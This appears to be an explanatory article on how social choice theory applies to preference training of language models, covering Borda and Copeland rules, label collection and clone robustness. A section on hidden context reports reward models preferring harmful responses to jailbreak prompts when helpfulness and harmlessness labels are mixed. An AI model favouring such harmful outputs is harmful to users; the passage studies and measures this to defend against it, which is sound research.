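# Where the Assumptions of Social Choice Theory Fail in AI Training, and Which Results Survive

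## What does classical social choice theory assume, and what does AI training do?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces it to eighteenth-century France, where the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda disagreed about who should win an election. It grew into a large field in the twentieth century through the work of Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black. Economists and political scientists use it to compare voting systems, and since about 2023 a growing number of researchers have applied it to training AI models. Developers of language models ask many people which of two responses is better, then train a single model on the answers. When people disagree, the training has to resolve the disagreement in some way. Halpern, Micha and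 colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that fitting a model to such answers is then a way of aggregating preferences, the subject of voting theory, as well as a form of statistical estimation.

The theorems of voting theory hold under stated assumptions about who votes, what they vote on, and what form their votes take. Preference training departs from nearly all of these assumptions.

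### The textbook model

The standard model has a finite set of alternatives and a finite set of voters, each of whom submits a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a ranking as complete (of any two alternatives, the voter puts one above the other) and transitive (a voter who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C). A preference profile lists every voter's ranking, and a voting rule is a function that takes a profile and returns a group decision. The rule is called a social choice function if the decision is a winner and a social welfare function if it is a ranking of all the alternatives.

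Arrow fixed the alternatives and the people first and asked for a rule before anyone knew the preferences, so the rule has to work for any profile of preferences. A ranking also doesn't record how strongly someone prefers one alternative to another. A voter who barely prefers A to B submits the same ballot as one who prefers A and loathes B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow thought this no loss because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

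A small profile shows most of what matters. Five people choose among three colours:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | red | green | blue |
| 3 | blue | red | green |

The **Borda count** gives an alternative one point for every alternative that a voter ranks below it, and adds up the points over all voters. With three colours, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Red wins with 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 points, while blue scores 3 × 2 = 6 and green scores 2 × 1 = 2. Counting pairwise comparisons gives the same totals. For example, two voters prefer red to blue and all five prefer red to green, which gives red 7 points.

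Yet three of the five prefer blue to both red and green. Blue is therefore the **Condorcet winner**, the alternative that a majority prefers to each of the others. The **Copeland rule** ranks alternatives by how many others they beat by majority, so blue scores 2, red 1 and green 0. Whenever a Condorcet winner exists, the Copeland rule selects it, because only that alternative beats all the others.

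Both answers are defensible. A narrow majority supports Blue, but two of the five voters rank it last, and nobody ranks Red last. *Voting Rules* (Singh, 2026) gives a smaller example, with three voters and four alternatives, in which the Borda count also does not select the Condorcet winner. In the encyclopedia's example, with 21 voters, the Condorcet winner gets 38 Borda points and loses to a rival with 44. Philosophers and voting theorists still disagree about which should win. Mathias Risse and Steven Brams favour the Condorcet winner, while Donald Saari and Michael Dummett favour the Borda winner.

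Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose one voter ranks three alternatives A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a **Condorcet cycle**, in which the majority preference is inconsistent even though each voter's ranking is consistent. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a 23-voter example of such a cycle, in which three well-known rules each put a different alternative first.

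Since the rules give different results and there is no correct answer to check them against, theorists compare the rules by their properties, which they call axioms, although Arrow described his as value judgments. Three axioms recur throughout the literature on AI training.

**Pareto optimality** requires that if every voter prefers one alternative to another, the collective ranking agrees. All five voters prefer red to green, so red must rank above green, and it does under both Borda and Copeland. This is a very weak requirement in the classical setting, where, as *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) points out, every standard voting method satisfies it.

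**Pairwise majority consistency** is a stronger requirement. If the majority verdicts on all the pairs form a ranking, the rule must return that ranking. In the colour example, they form the ranking blue, red, green. The Copeland rule returns this ranking, but the Borda count does not, since it puts red first.

**Independence of irrelevant alternatives** requires that the collective ranking of two alternatives depend only on how individuals rank those two. The Borda count violates this axiom. Suppose the two voters who ranked red, green, blue move green to last place and now rank red, blue, green. Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue, but blue now scores 8 against red's 7, so the winner changes from red to blue. Majority voting on each pair satisfies the axiom but can produce cycles. By Arrow's theorem, with three or more alternatives, no rule can turn every possible profile into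 a collective ranking and satisfy both this axiom and Pareto optimality, unless a single voter dictates the result.

### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing. Developers then usually fine-tune it on demonstrations of good answers. After that, they train it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. One reason for using RLHF is that people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer themselves, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey of the statistics involved.

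*Sampling two responses.* The developer obtains two responses to a prompt, typically by sampling from a model. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source.

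*Collecting a label.* A rater says which response is better, in this case GPT-4's. The record contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Some developers ask for a ranking of several responses and then split it into pairs. Either way, each label compares only two of the responses a model could have given.

*Fitting a reward model.* The developer now trains a function r that gives any response to any prompt a numerical score. Scores and labels meet in the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers response a to response b with probability

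P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the probability to about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 points to about 88 per cent. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Each label adds log(1 + exp(−d)) to the loss that training minimises, where d is the preferred response's lead over the rejected one. The label adds about 0.13 if the preferred response is 2 points ahead, but about 2.13 if it is 2 points behind, and training then pushes the scores in favour of the preferred response.

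In practice, developers build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. The rest of the network turns a prompt and response into a list of features (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, a model from Meta), and the score is a weighted sum of these features. The reward model can score responses nobody has rated because it can compute features for any response.

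*Training the policy.* The language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, is the policy. The developer adjusts it so that its responses earn high scores, and adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it stood before this stage. In symbols, training maximises

(average reward of the policy's responses) − τ × KL(policy, reference policy),

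where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty the policy could drift into territory where the reward model is wrong and collect high scores for bad answers.

In the ideal solution to this problem, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/τ). Suppose two responses were equally likely before training and their scores differ by 0.2. After training, the better-scoring one is about 1.2 times as likely as the other if τ = 1, and more than seven times as likely if τ = 0.1. Halpern and colleagues conclude that an aggregation error that looks minor in the reward model can become a large one in the finished policy. Some methods, of which direct preference optimisation is the best known, train the policy on the labels without an explicit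 reward model.

A fitted Bradley-Terry probability can be interpreted in two ways. If the probability that a beats b is 60 per cent, all raters may share one underlying standard and each pick a about six times in ten because the judgement is hard, or six raters in ten may firmly prefer a while the other four firmly prefer b. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases. Machine learning researchers usually assume the first, in which ratings vary randomly around a common truth and raters are interchangeable. Social choice theory assumes that people really disagree. In the colour example, three people prefer blue to red, two prefer red to blue, and nobody has made an error. Ge and colleagues argue that when differences of opinion are legitimate in this way, it is better to judge a training method by which axioms it satisfies.

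### Human labels, AI labels and written principles

Two surveys from 2026, by Liu and colleagues and by Halpern and colleagues, still treat human pairwise labels as the standard case, but these labels are no longer the only source of training signal. In constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues published in 2022, people write a list of principles and a language model compares responses. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, the developer gives this feedback model a prompt, some of the principles and two responses marked (A) and (B), and records the probability it assigns to each answer. The developer then trains the reward model on these probabilities instead of a person's choices.

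The mathematics of reward fitting is the same whoever produced the label, so results about it apply to AI raters too. However, using AI raters changes whose preferences the labels express. If one model labels every pair under one set of principles, disagreement among people largely vanishes from the data and moves to the choice of principles. Somebody still has to decide who contributes to them and what happens when two conflict. Halpern and colleagues describe a constitution as itself a product of preference aggregation. Conitzer and colleagues observe that Bai and colleagues assembled their constitution ad hoc, for research purposes.

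Liu and colleagues also cover training on verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Social choice theory has little to add there because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. It applies to the many aspects of model behaviour that have no automatic check, such as tone, caution, or how to handle a contested political question.

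### Where the two settings differ

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare the two problems on their alternatives, inputs, goals and evaluation. Perhaps the least obvious difference is that an election has to rank only the candidates on the ballot, while a reward model has to score every possible response, including those no rater has seen. Voting theorists evaluate a rule on the voters and alternatives at hand. They ask which axioms it satisfies, or measure its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the rule delivers. Machine learning researchers test performance on new cases. Halpern and colleagues identify three kinds of new case (unseen responses, unseen prompts, and users who were never among the raters) and add that the behaviour of the trained policy is what ultimately matters. A reward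 model with good properties can still produce a policy that lacks them.

Social choice theory and AI training also differ in whether they keep each person's judgments together. Voting theorists often want a rule to ignore who cast which ballot, so they use an anonymous profile, which lists only how many voters submitted each ranking. This still keeps every ballot whole. For example, if a profile lists two voters who rank red, green, blue, we know that the same two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The standard training loss treats labels as separate records, so a label for blue over red and a label for red over green count the same whether they came from one person or two.

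Classical social choice theory has no counterpart to the prompt. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can be treated as a separate small election, and Halpern and colleagues often fix a prompt and analyse it this way. Dai and Fleisig instead count the prompt and response together as one alternative, because the reward model must be able to score any such pair. This makes a single vast election in which no voter compares alternatives from different prompts. Conitzer and colleagues list other choices for the set of alternatives, including probability distributions over responses and all possible settings of the network's parameters, though they dismiss the latter as intractable.

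Arrow's framework also covers only a single decision. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on his theorem acknowledges, it does not cover recurring elections with new candidates and a new electorate each time. Developers of AI models can gather more labels during training. If the new responses come from the partly trained policy, the outcome of one round affects which responses are labeled in the next.

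*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that most work that combines alignment and social choice still adopts the classical setting, in which alternatives are labels with no structure. The first four rows of the table below follow Dai and Fleisig, and the last three extend their comparison.

| | Textbook social choice | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Fixed and finite, such as the candidates in an election | A structured but infinite space of prompts and responses, of which raters see only samples |
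| Inputs | A fixed set of voters, each of whom usually ranks every alternative | Raters who may not represent the population compare some of the pairs, with no guarantee about who judges what |
| Goal | A single winner, or the top few | A reward function that scores any alternative, including unseen ones |
| Evaluation | Axioms or distortion, for the given voters and alternatives | Accuracy of the reward model, or quality of the policy trained on it, over all possible prompts and responses |
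| Identity of raters | The profile keeps each voter's ballot whole, even without names | The standard loss treats each label as a separate record and all raters as interchangeable |
| Role of the prompt | None: everyone votes on the same question | Raters compare responses within a prompt, and one model must answer every prompt |
| Repetition | One decision | Further rounds of labels may follow, on responses that earlier rounds helped to shape |

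## Which voting rule does reward training apply when raters disagree?

When raters disagree, a reward model still gives each response a single score, and these scores rank the responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that under idealised conditions this ranking matches the Borda count. In the colour example, training on the five voters' comparisons would therefore rank red first, even though blue is the Condorcet winner.

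The central identity is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. All three assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was a true description of the data. The identity holds without that assumption, so it also applies to people who really disagree.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Take one prompt with a finite list of responses, and let p(a, b) be the share of raters who prefer a to b. The derivation needs three conditions:

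- Raters compare every pair of responses equally often.
- There are enough labels for the observed shares to match the true ones.
- The reward function is unrestricted, so training can set each response's score independently of the others.

Write σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) for the Bradley-Terry probability that a response with a lead of d points wins. The pair (a, b) then adds this much to the training loss:

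−p(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(b, a) log σ(r(b) − r(a)).

If we raise a's score slightly, this quantity changes at the rate σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a, b), which is a's predicted win rate against b minus its observed win rate. At the optimum these differences, added up over all of a's rivals, must come to zero. Otherwise a small change to a's score would reduce the loss. So for every response a,

sum over rivals b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over rivals b of p(a, b).

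The right-hand side is a's Borda count divided by the number of voters. Dividing both sides by the number of rivals shows that a's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate.

We still have to show that a response with a higher score has a higher Borda count. Suppose *a* has a higher score than *b*. Under the model, *a* is more likely than *b* to beat any third response, and *a* beats *b* with probability greater than one half. Therefore *a* has the higher predicted total. Predicted and observed totals are equal, so *a* also has the higher Borda count. By the same reasoning, two responses with equal scores have equal Borda counts.

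Only the averages have to match, and the model can be badly wrong about a particular pair. For the colour profile, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green:

| Comparison | Share of voters who agree | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red beats blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red beats green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue beats green | 60% | 78% |

In both columns, the average win rate is 70 per cent for red, 60 per cent for blue and 20 per cent for green. Yet the model predicts that red beats blue, while most voters prefer blue. Collecting more labels from the same population would not correct this, because no three scores can reproduce the voters' three pairwise percentages.

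The loss does follow the majority when there is only one pair to fit. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) points out that the best lead for a over b is then log(p(a, b) / p(b, a)), which is positive when the majority prefers a. On the red-blue labels alone, blue would lead by 0.41. But everyone prefers red to green, and the Bradley-Terry formula never reaches a probability of 1, so widening the gap between red and green always reduces the loss on those labels. Fitting them raises red's score above blue's.

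In the ideal solution of the reinforcement learning stage, the higher an answer's Borda count, the more its probability increases relative to the reference policy. If the three colours start out equally likely and the penalty weight τ is 1, the trained model answers red 51 per cent of the time, blue 38 per cent and green 11 per cent. With τ = 0.1, it answers red about 95 per cent of the time.

Whether this outcome is bad depends on whether the Borda winner or the Condorcet winner should be preferred, which is an old dispute. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options, which could be an advantage for an assistant that serves millions of people. The classic complaint about the Borda count is that it systematically favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

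### When raters compare some pairs more often than others

Halpern and colleagues prove the result whenever the developer draws both responses independently from the same distribution, which is a weaker condition than equal sampling. The scores then follow a weighted Borda count, in which a rival counts for more if the model generates it often.

The weights can decide the winner. In the colour example, red leads because every voter prefers it to green. If green makes up less than a fifth of the sampled responses, that preference has too little weight to keep red ahead, and blue comes first, even though no voter has changed their mind and green cannot win in either case. Adding near-duplicates of a response shifts the weights in a similar way.

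Real datasets can violate even this condition, for example if a developer collects more labels on close or important pairs. At the optimum, each response's total predicted wins still equal its total observed wins, but each response now faces a different mix of opponents. A high win rate may therefore reflect weak opponents, and the argument connecting scores to Borda counts no longer holds. If raters compare red with blue more than twice as often as they compare either with green, blue moves into first place.

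*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) examines which voting axioms this kind of fitting satisfies. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025), Xiao, Shi and colleagues credit that paper with the first proof that the fitting can violate pairwise majority consistency. The counterexample in that proof relies on different numbers of comparisons for different pairs.

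Uneven sampling can reverse even a unanimous preference. Suppose three people rank four responses A, B, D, C, five rank them C, A, B, D, and two rank them D, C, A, B. All ten prefer A to B, but raters are only asked to compare A with C, C with D, and B with D. A wins 30 per cent of its comparisons with C, C and D are tied, and B wins 80 per cent of its comparisons with D. The fitted scores are −0.85 for A, 0 for C and D, and 1.39 for B, which puts B above A. This could not happen with equal sampling and an unrestricted reward function, because the Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality. But a real reward model computes every score from shared parameters, so the guarantee can fail even with equal sampling.

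### One label per pair

Developers often ask only one person about each pair of responses, since a second opinion doubles the cost. Xiao and colleagues show that this changes the voting rule. They assume that exactly one rater labels each pair of responses to a prompt, though different raters may label different pairs. Every win rate in the dataset is then either 0 or 1. The Borda count adds up these win rates, so it equals the number of rivals that a response beats, which is its Copeland score. If one response wins all of its comparisons, training ranks it first, and if the labels form a complete ranking, training returns that ranking.

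The Borda count violates several majority axioms, yet RLHF works well in practice. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because developers collect data in a way that makes the violations disappear.

The theorem has a technical gap that is easy to repair. A response that wins every comparison has an observed win rate of 1, which no finite score can match, so the loss keeps falling as the response's score rises and has no optimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already handled this case by adding a small penalty on the squares of the scores. The penalized loss always has exactly one optimum, and they prove that it still ranks responses in Borda order.

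A more serious limitation is that this theorem concerns the majority in the dataset, where only one person labels each pair. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a certain response to each of nine rivals, which makes it the Condorcet winner in the population. If a randomly chosen person labels each pair, independently of the others, the response wins all nine comparisons with probability 0.6 to the ninth power, or about 1 per cent. It can still finish first with fewer wins, but on average it wins only 5.4 comparisons. If the rivals are evenly matched among themselves, each wins 4.4 on average, and at least one of the nine will usually equal or overtake it.

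The colour example makes the difference from the Copeland rule visible. Give each of the three pairs to a random voter:

- With probability 40 per cent the red-blue label favours red. Red also beats green, so it finishes first.
- With probability 36 per cent blue beats both red and green and finishes first.
- With probability 24 per cent the labels form a cycle (blue beats red, red beats green, green beats blue), and all three colours get the same score.

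Blue is the Condorcet winner among the five voters, but red is more likely to come first. Each colour's expected number of wins, over the random choice of raters, is its Borda count divided by the number of voters. Single-label training gives a noisy estimate of the population's Borda ranking, and the theorem does not guarantee that the population's Condorcet winner comes first.

The result changes again if one person judges all the responses to a prompt. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2022 procedure from Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, in which a labeler ranked between four and nine responses. If the labeler's ranking is consistent, the data for that prompt contain no disagreement, and an unrestricted reward function would reproduce that ranking. In the colour example, blue would win if the labeler came from the group of three, and red would win if the labeler came from the group of two.

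Xiao and colleagues also find that training on a single label per pair can violate Pareto optimality. If the labels form a cycle, every response gets the same score, even though all the available labels on any given pair agree. They call the majority consistency of current practice "largely incidental", a by-product of limited budgets. The theorem seems a weak explanation of why RLHF succeeds, to the extent that success means satisfying most people and not just the person who happened to label each pair.

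### Majority labels and new loss functions

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose asking several people about each pair and training only on the majority verdict. Every win rate again becomes 0 or 1, but now it represents a group. For the colour profile, the labels become blue over red, blue over green and red over green, and training returns the ranking blue, red, green. If every rater has a complete ranking and every pair gets a majority label, the method satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, and always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

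Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments already reduce their labels to majority votes, usually because the developers regard minority labels as noise. Those developers have moved from the Borda count towards the Copeland rule, perhaps unintentionally. A majority label also discards the size of the majority, so a 51–49 vote has the same effect as a 99–1 vote.

Collecting enough labels is expensive, and Xiao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their method. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of people prefer one response to each of its nine rivals. With five independent raters per pair, that response wins any given majority vote 68 per cent of the time, but it wins all nine only 3 per cent of the time. With 101 raters per pair, it wins all nine a little over 80 per cent of the time, but comparing all 45 pairs of the ten responses would take 4,545 labels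 for a single prompt.

A developer can also change the loss function instead of the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out which voting rules a loss function can implement in principle when training uses only the share of raters who prefer each response to each other one. It can implement the Copeland rule. Among rules that award points for each place in a ranking, it can implement only the Borda count and rescaled versions of it. Their proof compares two ways that a pair of voters could rank three alternatives. In the first, the rankings are B, A, C and C, A, B. In the second, they are A, B, C and C, B, A. In both cases, each alternative wins half of its comparisons with each other one, but the voters' first choices are B and C in the first case and A and C in the second. A loss function that uses only the win rates can't distinguish the two cases, so it can't implement a rule that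 counts first choices.

An and colleagues designed losses for two of the rules that remain. One is the **Kemeny rule**, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual pairwise judgments. For the colour profile, the ranking blue, red, green contradicts 4 of the 15 judgments and the Borda ranking red, blue, green contradicts 5. This count is awkward for a training algorithm because it jumps whenever two responses swap places. Their Soft Kemeny loss replaces the jump with a smooth curve. The loss for each label is σ(−d/τ), where d is the preferred response's lead and τ is now a temperature that sets how sharp the curve is. At low temperatures the loss is close to 0 if the scores agree with the label and close to 1 if they don't. An and colleagues prove that, as the temperature falls, the optimum approaches the best Kemeny ranking that the model can represent. But the curve also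 becomes almost flat at both ends, so a label that the scores contradict by a wide margin hardly affects training.

Their Soft Copeland loss gives each label a bounded reward for agreement and adds a penalty on large leads:

−tanh(β(σ(d/τ) − 1/2)) + (λ/2)d².

The number β controls how quickly the reward levels off, and λ sets the penalty. An and colleagues prove that this loss orders any single pair by majority. They also show that, for a fixed set of scores, a smoothed tally of wins converges to a Copeland count.

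Neither result establishes that the scores that minimise the loss over many pairs follow the Copeland rule, and a short calculation suggests that they don't. As β grows and λ shrinks, the loss on each label approaches −1 if the scores agree with it and +1 if they disagree. Minimising the total loss then means minimising the number of disagreements, which is the Kemeny rule again. If the penalty on large leads dominates instead, the optimal scores return to Borda order. In the limit of large β and small λ, the method should still rank a Condorcet winner first, because the Kemeny rule always does, but when there is no such winner the Kemeny and Copeland rules can disagree.

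An and colleagues tested both losses on synthetic preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, where each alternative had its own free score. Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority but was unreliable when alternatives were nearly tied. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the Bradley-Terry loss did. An and colleagues did not train a language model, so how these losses behave in a full RLHF pipeline remains open.

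### Hidden context

Differences between people are only one source of conflicting labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term **hidden context** for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week, a lapse of attention, or the criterion the rater was told to apply. Their theorem covers all of these, so the Borda count averages over contexts just as it averages over voters.

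The motivating example is an assistant that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Leaving the information out spares the majority a small inconvenience but seriously harms the minority. The labels record which response each user preferred but not how strongly, so the majority's mild preference prevails.

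This problem need not arise if disagreement is only noise. Suppose a response's utility in each context is its average utility plus a random error. If the errors are independent, follow the same distribution for every response and meet a mild technical condition, the learned scores rank responses by average utility. This model fits the usual assumption that raters share one standard and make errors, but not the grant example, where the low-income students' utility for one response is far from the average.

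The Borda count can also pick a different winner from both majority vote and average utility. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response A is worth 10 to 60 per cent of people and nothing to the rest. Response B is worth 3 to 90 per cent and 1 to the others, who get nothing from A. Response C is worth 2 to everyone. A has the highest average utility, at 6 against 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and 60 per cent of people prefer it to each rival. But B wins 90 per cent of comparisons with C and 40 per cent with A, so its average win rate is 65 per cent against A's 60, and training ranks B first.

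For an experiment with language models, the researchers used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained on all the labels doesn't receive the criterion as an input. At first this made little difference, because the harmlessness comparisons mostly used prompts that invited harmful behaviour, so the model could infer the criterion from the prompt. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the original criterion, it agreed with the human label 63 per cent of the time.

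They then fine-tuned reward models from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful response, and how often it agreed with human judgments in the dataset's helpfulness test set.

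| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with human helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of label kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that mixing two competing criteria in one reward model is one cause of jailbreaks.

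Their own remedy, **distributional preference learning**, replaces the single score with a distribution of possible scores for each response. A wide distribution indicates that the labels conflict. In one version of the method, the estimated share of variation due to the responses themselves, rather than to hidden context, was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. The method could therefore detect the conflict without knowing which criterion was used for each label.

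Detecting the conflict did not by itself make the model safer. When the two versions of the method used average scores, they ranked the harmful response higher in 30.5 and 32.1 per cent of cases, more often than the standard model did. Using a pessimistic score from near the bottom of each response's distribution reduced these figures to 20.3 and 13.4 per cent, with accuracy on helpfulness at about 66 per cent for both.

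The experiment shows that hidden context can matter for a language model, but provides only indirect evidence for the Borda count. The researchers did not compute Borda scores for the chatbot responses, and many other ways of mixing the two criteria would also have produced a figure between 3.7 and 52.4 per cent. They judged the reward models by their choices between existing responses and did not train a policy on them. They compared learned scores directly with the Borda count in a separate synthetic test, where each alternative was a number between 0 and 1. An alternative below 0.8 had a utility equal to its value. One above 0.8 had a utility of either twice its value or zero, with equal probability, so its average utility still equalled its value. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, which drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 once alternatives exceed 0.8.

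Later simulations by An and colleagues support the same conclusion. An and colleagues drew a hidden context for each comparison and varied how common each context was. The Bradley-Terry loss often failed to rank the Condorcet winner first, but Soft Kemeny always ranked it first, and Soft Copeland did when the winner's majorities were stable.

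## What happens when the alternatives cannot be listed?

Every calculation so far started from a short list of alternatives, such as three colours or ten responses, but a prompt does not come with one. A vocabulary of a million words allows 10^300 texts of 50 words. Raters can compare only the few that somebody has generated, so a voting rule can count votes only on those.

### The sampling model sets the agenda

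The language model itself usually generates the alternatives, so it has what political scientists call agenda-setting power, the power to decide which options reach a vote. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the 2016 Brexit referendum as an example. British voters could choose to stay in the European Union or to leave, but not an intermediate arrangement, even if more of them would have supported one.

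Suppose a model gives a certain kind of answer once in a hundred tries. A sample of 50 responses then has a 60 per cent chance of containing no such answer, even if every rater would have preferred it. The reward model can still score the missing answer, but raters will not have compared it with any other.

As the previous section showed, a rival also counts for more if the model generates it often. The same holds without a finite list. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write the training loss as an average over pairs of responses drawn independently from one distribution. If we call this distribution μ and repeat the derivation from the previous section, we get, for every response a that the model can generate,

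average over y from μ of σ(r(a) − r(y)) = average over y from μ of p(a, y).

The right-hand side is the probability that a random rater prefers response a to one drawn at random from the model, where p(a, a) counts as one half. This is the weighted Borda count again. If two developers use the same raters but different models, their reward models can rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

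### Near-duplicates

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer. In the colour example, two voters rank red, green, blue and three rank blue, red, green. Now add copies of red, sample all the responses equally often, and assume that raters split evenly between any two copies. Each response's Borda count, divided by the number of voters, is then:

| Copies of red | Each red | Blue | Green | First place |
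|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | Red |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 | Red |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 | Tie |
| 4 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.4 | Blue |

Blue beats each new copy of red with 60 per cent of the vote, while each existing red gets only half a point from it. Adding copies of red therefore hurts red, whereas copies of blue would help blue and copies of green would help red. This is because, as the previous section showed, red leads only while green makes up more than a fifth of the sample. Three copies of red bring green's share down to exactly a fifth.

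That outcome depends on the even split. If every rater thinks one copy of red is slightly better than the other, that copy scores 2.4 and blue still scores 1.8, so duplication widens red's lead. A developer who doesn't know how raters judge the copies can't predict how the duplicates will change the result.

Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if copies of a candidate cannot change the outcome in this way. The Copeland rule would keep blue in first place here, because blue beats every copy of red. But it isn't independent of clones either. In a Condorcet cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a second copy of C gives B two victories and puts it first.

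Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted the idea to reward models. They describe each response by a vector of features, such as a text embedding, so that similar responses lie close together. A training method is **robust to approximate clones** if, for any set of sampled responses and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a new response within ε of an existing one

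- changes the reward of each existing response by at most δ, and
- gives the two near-duplicates rewards that differ by at most δ.

The definition applies when the win rates in the data match those in the population. Without that condition, a duplicate could be useful because it brings extra labels. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard method, Bradley-Terry fitting with a small penalty on the squares of the scores, is not robust. The colour example suggests why, since an exact copy changes the scores even though it lies at distance zero, so no ε is small enough.

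Their remedy weights each sampled response by the share of the whole response space that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. The loss on each comparison is multiplied by the weights of both responses. For example, suppose the space is a unit square with sampled responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-duplicate of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1), the first two weights become 0.34 and about 0.24. The two near-duplicates together get 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 that (1, 1) had alone.

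The weighted method ranks responses by their weighted average win rate. If each colour occupies a third of the space, copies of red share red's third, so red stays first however many copies the model produces. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust to approximate clones, provided that a small change in a response's features can cause only a proportionally small change in any rater's reward.

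If green occupied less than a fifth of the space, however, blue would come first. The outcome no longer depends on how often the model repeats itself, but it still depends on the features and on where the developer draws the boundary of the space. Procaccia and colleagues show that the weighted loss approximates the loss from sampling the whole space evenly. This may not be the right target, because much of a high-dimensional embedding space may correspond to no text that anyone would write. The smoothness assumption can also fail. For example, two medical answers that differ by one digit in a dosage may be close in the embedding but very different in value.

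Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on responses to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and also simulated three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward on the original data, but art overtook it once the researchers added near-duplicates. The weighted method gave roughly the same averages on both datasets. Procaccia and colleagues say this test doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. Their theory also assumes that every pair is compared many times, but a newly generated response typically appears in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses into clusters and treating each cluster as an alternative.

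### How likely are cycles?

Adding responses that really differ also makes majority preferences more likely to contain a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is tied, some reward function agrees with the majority on every pair exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. They also show that any cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so checking triples is enough.

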